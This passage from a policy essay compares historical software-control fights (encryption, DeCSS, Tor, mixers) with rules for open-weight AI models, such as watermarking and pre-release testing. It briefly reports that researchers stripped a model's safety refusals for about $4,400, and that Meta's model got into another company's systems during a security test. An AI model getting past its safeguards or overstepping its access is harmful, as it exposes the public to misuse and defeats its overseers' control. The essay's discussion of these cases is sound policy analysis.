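A ban on business use would not protect businesses from attackers who use the same models. The chairs describe attacks on South Korean banks in which the intruder reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. They also report that researchers cut the share of dangerous requests that Zhipu's latest model refused from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400. A criminal could do the same with a private copy.

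## What the cases share, where they differ and what they predict

A developer could lose a confrontation even though the people who wanted the file kept it, so the table lists the five outcomes separately, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Case | Developer | Intermediaries | Users | Files | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption exports | Zimmermann investigated, never charged | MIT blocked foreign downloads but sold the book abroad | Foreigners got PGP, but weaker browsers | Abroad within days | Relaxed in 2000 |
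| DeCSS | Corley lost; Johansen acquitted | Some sites removed it; large Linux distributions omit its successor | A few extra steps on Linux | Still online, with a better successor | In force |
| Tor | No known order to change the program | Police searched relay volunteers; Russian providers block the network | Between a fifth and two-thirds fewer in Russia | Still available | Russian block in force |
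| Gun files | Defense Distributed obeyed orders and sued | A printer maker took back its printer | Can use other publishers | Still online | In force |
| Mixers | Four convictions in the Netherlands and New York | Several cut off Tornado Cash, some before they had to | Many left, then returned | Contracts still running; Samourai's code forked | Sanctions lifted; criminal laws unchanged |
| Age checks | GrapheneOS refused; no known penalty | Motorola may have to comply | No known change | Still online | Open source exempt in California, barring a veto; Brazil's law in force |
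| EU duties on AI developers | No declared refusal known | DeepSeek's app left Italian app stores in a privacy case | Italians could still run the model | Never targeted | In force, with a partial open-source exemption |
| AI image generators | No declared refusal known | Civitai's card processor dropped it | Many moved to Hugging Face | Thousands uploaded again | Marking duties in force; hosts follow in January |
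| Chinese models in the US | Moonshot threatened, not ordered | Still hosting | Companies still using them | Still public | Few restrictions |

No government removed a file from circulation in any of these cases, though in several none tried. This did little to help some of the developers, such as Pertsev, who was in prison while Tornado Cash kept running.

### Conditions that went with successful refusal

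Suppose a refusal counts as a success if the distributor avoids a serious penalty and keeps offering the software without the feature or restriction the state wanted. By that standard, VideoLAN has succeeded with its DVD library and GrapheneOS has succeeded so far, while Corley and the mixer developers failed.

Having no revenue helped volunteers because they had no sales for a judge to halt and no fees for a prosecutor to trace, whereas Samourai's founders had to give up millions. But it did not fully protect them. DVD CCA sued Bunner over a file he gave away, and Russian police held Bogatov for months because he ran a relay at home.

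Living outside the country that made the rule helped more, at least against civil penalties. It gave much less protection against criminal charges. American prosecutors had one of Samourai's founders arrested in Portugal, and American agents arrested Sklyarov when he came to a conference in the United States. A developer who relies on living abroad may still have to be careful about where they travel.

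Being unable to perform a duty was a good argument before legislators. It helped Linux distributions in California and helped open-source companies get rid of the duty to revoke irrevocable licences. Criminal courts are less sympathetic to developers who made themselves unable to comply, as Pertsev found. GrapheneOS cannot use this argument, since it could easily add a question about age.

Commercial allies were the factor most consistently associated with a change in the law. Software exporters wanted the encryption controls relaxed, Coinbase paid for the lawsuit against the Tornado Cash sanctions, and GitHub and Hugging Face lobbied for the change to California's licence rule. The DeCSS defendants faced the film industry without comparable backing, and the law they broke is still in force.

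Distributors of open weights have powerful allies. Slater counts Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations behind the summer's letter in favour of open weights. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google were missing at first but signed within days. However, the signatories were opposing restrictions on publishing and using models. Most of them could easily add a watermark or write a training summary, so they might be much less willing to help a distributor who refused to.

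A sympathetic purpose seems to have mattered more to legislators than to judges. Kaplan dismissed the Linux argument, and the Norwegian judges considered what buyers could do with their discs only because Norwegian law made it relevant.

These conditions are hard to separate. A volunteer project abroad usually has no revenue and often has a popular cause. Nobody can test whether PGP and the lawsuits would have changed the export rules in the 1990s without the software companies' lobbying.

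### The distributors nobody remembers

Anyone who looks only at famous cases, such as Corley's and Bunner's, will also overestimate how often distributors resist, because people who gave in at once seldom became famous. The DeCSS dispute is unusual in having some figures on this. Well over a third of the sites targeted in the industry's first round of letters came down before any judge had ruled, and only Bunner appealed the Californian order.

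The cases also leave out some successful refusals, such as when a developer abroad ignores a rule and no official notices. Officials also choose whom to pursue, and they probably prefer defendants with servers, customers and embarrassing messages. The mixer convictions are therefore better evidence about people who run a business than about the average person who uploads a file. The cases can help explain how an outcome came about, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

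### 442 bytes and 1.56 terabytes

DeCSS was so small that protesters could print it on a T-shirt. Charles Hannum wrote a version that took up only 442 bytes, according to Smith in *Tiny C code bests seven-line DVD decoder*. Kimi K3's files total about 1.56 terabytes, according to the chip maker AMD (2026), which is about 3.5 billion times as much data.

Kimi K3's 1.5609 trillion bytes are about 12.5 trillion bits. At a steady 100 megabits per second, they take about 124,900 seconds, or nearly 35 hours, to download.

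| | Hannum's DVD program | Muse Glimmer 30B, compressed | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 442 bytes | 16.8 GB | 1,561 GB |
| Download at 100 megabits per second | 35 millionths of a second | 22 minutes | 34.7 hours |
| Storage | A T-shirt | A cheap memory stick | A 2 TB disk |
| Hardware to run it | An ordinary PC | A gaming graphics card with 24 GB of memory | Eight data-centre processors with 288 GiB each |

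A determined person could download K3 in a day and a half and store it on a disk. Running it is much harder. The model uses only 16 of its 896 specialised parts, called experts, for each piece of text. But different pieces of text need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory for the model to run at a useful speed. In AMD's test, each of the eight processors held about 191 GiB of weights. Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors, according to Northflank, a company that sells cloud hosting. The weights alone would fill more than 60 gaming cards with 24 GB of memory each.

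Almost everyone who uses K3 therefore depends on a company that owns or rents out machines that can run it, and a government can regulate that company. K3's files may be as hard to destroy as DeCSS was, but most people cannot do much with the files alone.

Small models are more like DeCSS. Meta released Muse Glimmer in August 2026 to run on people's own computers without a network connection. According to meta-models' *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the model's download page, the full-precision version needs 64 GB of graphics memory. Meta also made a 16.8 GB version by storing each weight in about four bits, and measured an average loss of 1% across 15 benchmarks. Once someone has downloaded it, no cloud company is involved in running it.

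Small models also trail large ones by less than their size suggests. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a gaming card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier, though it warned that the real gap might be longer because developers often tune small models for benchmarks. On VCT, a test of practical knowledge in virology, meta-models reports scores of 48% for Kimi K3 and 43.5% for Google's Gemma 4, which has about a ninetieth as many parameters.

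If this pattern continues, a government that controls the use of large models through data centres mostly just delays uncontrolled use, because a model with similar abilities may run on a home computer a year or so later. The delay could still be useful, for example for fixing software that the large model is good at attacking, but it would do little for a rule meant to last, such as a requirement to mark every picture.

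### Few companies can train a frontier model

Training a leading AI model costs far more than writing DeCSS, which a teenager and some online acquaintances could do. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with roughly a tenth going to the final training of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Among Chinese developers of open-weight models, Z.ai spent $216 million and MiniMax spent $141 million over about a year.

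Developers with budgets like these cannot stay anonymous, because they need investors, staff and large contracts for computing power. Z.ai and MiniMax both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Officials therefore know who is likely to release the next powerful open-weight model and can approach the developer before the release. This visibility exposes a company to its own government, though it does not put the company within reach of a foreign court, as Moonshot shows.

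Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training costs are growing by a factor of 3.5 a year, which should keep the number of frontier developers small. The same page shows chips delivering 49% more performance per dollar each year, so matching an older model keeps getting cheaper. Companies that follow the leaders may also save money by skipping failed experiments, though Denain and Wu found the evidence for this inconclusive. Training costs limit who can build an original model, but modifying a published one can cost a few thousand dollars or less, which a pseudonymous hobbyist can afford.

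### Control through intermediaries

The law professor Lawrence Lessig described this kind of control in *Code version 2.0* (2006), long before anyone published AI weights. He treated software as a form of regulation alongside law, social norms and markets. A DVD player that blocks copying restrains its owner much as a statute might, so a government can regulate people indirectly by making companies change their code. Lessig thought open code limited this power, because users can find and remove a feature the government ordered. Ageless Linux did much the same when it published instructions for removing MidnightBSD's age signal.

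In *When Code Isn't Law* (2003), Tim Wu, another law professor, examined programmers who avoid a law instead of lobbying to change it, much as a tax lawyer looks for a loophole. His main example was file sharing. Copyright owners had relied on a few gatekeepers, such as publishers and broadcasters, to prevent mass copying, and file-sharing programs let people copy music without going through them.

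Jack Goldsmith and Wu were more optimistic about governments in *Who Controls the Internet?* They argued that a country can control much of what foreigners put online through companies on its own territory, including internet providers, search engines and payment firms. This control is imperfect, but it can work if it makes the forbidden thing too much trouble for most people. Wu's *Strategic Law Avoidance Using the Internet* (2017) later described the book as a chronicle of some of the early and "more outlandish" stages of the internet's challenge to law.

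Goldsmith and Wu's argument fits Tor in Russia and Kimi K3, which most people cannot use without a company's help. Wu's earlier argument about file sharing fits Muse Glimmer, whose users need a host only to download the file once. After that, a government has no gatekeeper to approach. It could ask graphics card makers to block certain models, but no such measure has come up in these cases, and it would affect every card owner.

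### A nonprofit refuses to mark its pictures

Suppose a Canadian nonprofit publishes an image model early in 2027 and announces that it will never add the hidden disclosure that California requires. It says artists should not have to carry a tracking signal in their work. The model is a modified copy of FLUX.2 klein, which runs on a gaming card with about 13 GB of memory. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B* reports that the code for running the weights includes an example of watermarking, so the nonprofit only has to leave that example out.

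California's attorney general would probably start with the nonprofit. The blog The Build calls the words about technical feasibility "the actual escape hatch" for open-weight developers, but they would not help a developer who refused to add even an ordinary mark. At $5,000 a day, the nonprofit could owe $500,000 after 100 days, but the state would have the same trouble collecting the money in Canada as it would with the GrapheneOS Foundation. The fine would probably go unpaid and the model would stay unmarked. VideoLAN offers some support for this, since nobody is known to have sued it over libdvdcss. A nonprofit in San Francisco would fare worse, because a judge could order it to take the model down and it would probably obey, as Corley did.

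The attorney general could then send the nonprofit's announcement to Hugging Face. Hugging Face would then know that the model broke the law, so it would probably delete the model or block Californians from downloading it. GitHub removed Tornado Cash's code with much less legal reason. Some users would upload the model elsewhere, as they did after Civitai banned models of real people, but probably for a smaller audience.

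A payment firm is a less promising target. Civitai's card processor dropped it over sexual material, but unmarked images of landscapes are unlikely to worry the firm that handles the nonprofit's donations. California's law gives payment firms no duty to act. An official who pressed them to act could be sued, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the National Rifle Association could sue a New York regulator accused of pressing insurers to drop it. The nonprofit would probably keep receiving donations, and the weights would still be online if it didn't.

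Next, a company in Los Angeles builds the model into a website that makes posters. If the company counts as the producer of a system that the public can use, it has its own duty to mark the pictures. It can do this without the nonprofit's permission by running a marking program on each poster before the customer receives it. It would almost certainly comply, as mainstream DVD player makers did, because it has customers to lose and officials can find it. An official with a small staff might do best to start with this company and not pursue the nonprofit.

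The last person is a student who downloads the model and makes pictures at home. The Act does not require the student to mark them, and the attorney general has no practical way to discover them. These pictures would stay unmarked, just as people still use libdvdcss to watch DVDs without a licensed player. There could be many such users. The page for the original FLUX model shows about 229,000 downloads in a month, though some are by automated systems and one person can make several.

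Bypassing a refuser works only when someone else can do what it refuses to do. The outcome would therefore be different if the nonprofit refused to describe its training data, because the poster company could not write the description instead. Hugging Face could refuse to host undocumented models, but that would pressure the nonprofit without producing the missing information.

### Should duties follow control?

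Slater thinks California's legislators went wrong by picturing one company that develops a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens afterwards. He argues that duties should reflect "an actor's actual knowledge and control". He gives the EU's Cyber Resilience Act as another example of this approach. The Act mostly leaves out free software supplied outside commercial activity and creates lighter duties for "open-source software stewards", organisations that support a project without selling it. In the hypothetical case, Slater's principle would put the marking duty on the poster company.

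Mark MacCarthy argues in Tech Policy Press that developers of open and closed models should have the same duty to reduce risks. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got into another company's systems during a security test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy doesn't think the way Meta distributes the newer model justifies testing it less thoroughly.

Critics of this view say that safeguards in an open model are pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that users can also remove safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation, and that this is no reason to leave them out. The reply is only partly convincing, because the developer of a closed model can cut off a customer who removes safeguards, while the developer of an open model may never find out.

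A duty to test a model before release fits both Slater's principle and MacCarthy's, because the developer then has the only copy and knows more about it than anybody else. The two principles differ when a model fails the test and no safeguard would survive publication. MacCarthy would ban a dangerous model that failed. It is unclear what Slater's principle would require, because that depends on when control is measured. The developer has complete control on the day before release and almost none on the day after. If only the later date counts, a developer can escape a duty by publishing, which is close to the argument that failed for Pertsev. Measuring control at the moment of release would avoid this, but it could also justify the kind of ban on open models that Slater's allies oppose.

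A duty based on knowledge has a similar weakness, since people can avoid it by not finding out. A host that never checks its image models is safer under California's law than one that checks them. Legislators could require reasonable checks, though even those would be expensive for small hosts.

MacCarthy's case for a ban depends on intermediaries that American law can reach. People who wanted a forbidden model would have to get it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from a company like Amazon. This argument fits Kimi K3 better than Muse Glimmer, which people could share on memory sticks. MacCarthy accepts that foreign hosts and developers are a real difficulty and hopes that the United States and China will cooperate against dangerous models. Khawam similarly thinks export controls can still work after publication if they apply at the right chokepoints.

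Slater has the better argument for most model-level rules. A marking duty can still work if some hobbyists' pictures go unmarked, and applying it to people who run services would cover most public use without outlawing volunteer projects. MacCarthy's argument is stronger for the rare model that could help someone cause mass deaths, because a single copy in the wrong hands matters and the only effective time to act is before release.

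### Who is a conscientious objector?

Very few of the people in these cases fit the label "conscientious objector". GrapheneOS fits best, because its developers refused openly, gave their reasons and accepted that they might lose sales. DB48X also fits, on a smaller scale. Both fall short of Rawls's definition in one respect, because no official is known to have given either project a direct order. The Tor Project has promised to refuse such an order but is not known to have received one.

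The other developers may deserve admiration, but not as conscientious objectors. Bernstein, Junger and Karn asked permission and went to court. Ageless Linux is preparing for civil disobedience. OpenBSD and VideoLAN worked from countries with less restrictive laws. Zimmermann hid the facts that might have led to his conviction, and the Samourai founders ran a business that sought criminals as customers. None of the three AI companies refused an order as a matter of conscience. Meta declined a voluntary code, DeepSeek said a law did not apply to it, and Civitai left Britain because compliance cost too much.

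The label "conscientious objector" would suit an individual employee better than it would suit most projects. If an engineer at an AI company objected to building a tracking signal, the company could give the task to a colleague, as the German army could reassign the major's program.

An exemption for a whole project would probably attract people who do not share the objection. The American draft is a rough comparison. In 1965 and 1970 the Supreme Court widened the exemption to cover objectors without conventional religious beliefs, and by 1972 more men were gaining objector status than were being drafted. The wider exemption explains only part of this, because the war had become unpopular and the draft was shrinking. But men gained the status in these numbers even though they had to persuade a local board that they were sincere, and most then owed two years of civilian work.

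A software exemption can be much easier to claim. California's requires only a suitable licence, which a company can adopt quickly whatever it believes. Distributors could profit from a similar exemption from the marking rule, because some customers prefer pictures that nobody can identify as AI-made. Legislators could limit it to distributors who earn nothing from the model and who state clearly that its pictures carry no mark. This would exclude most opportunists, but anyone could still download a sincere objector's model and use it for reasons the objector does not share.
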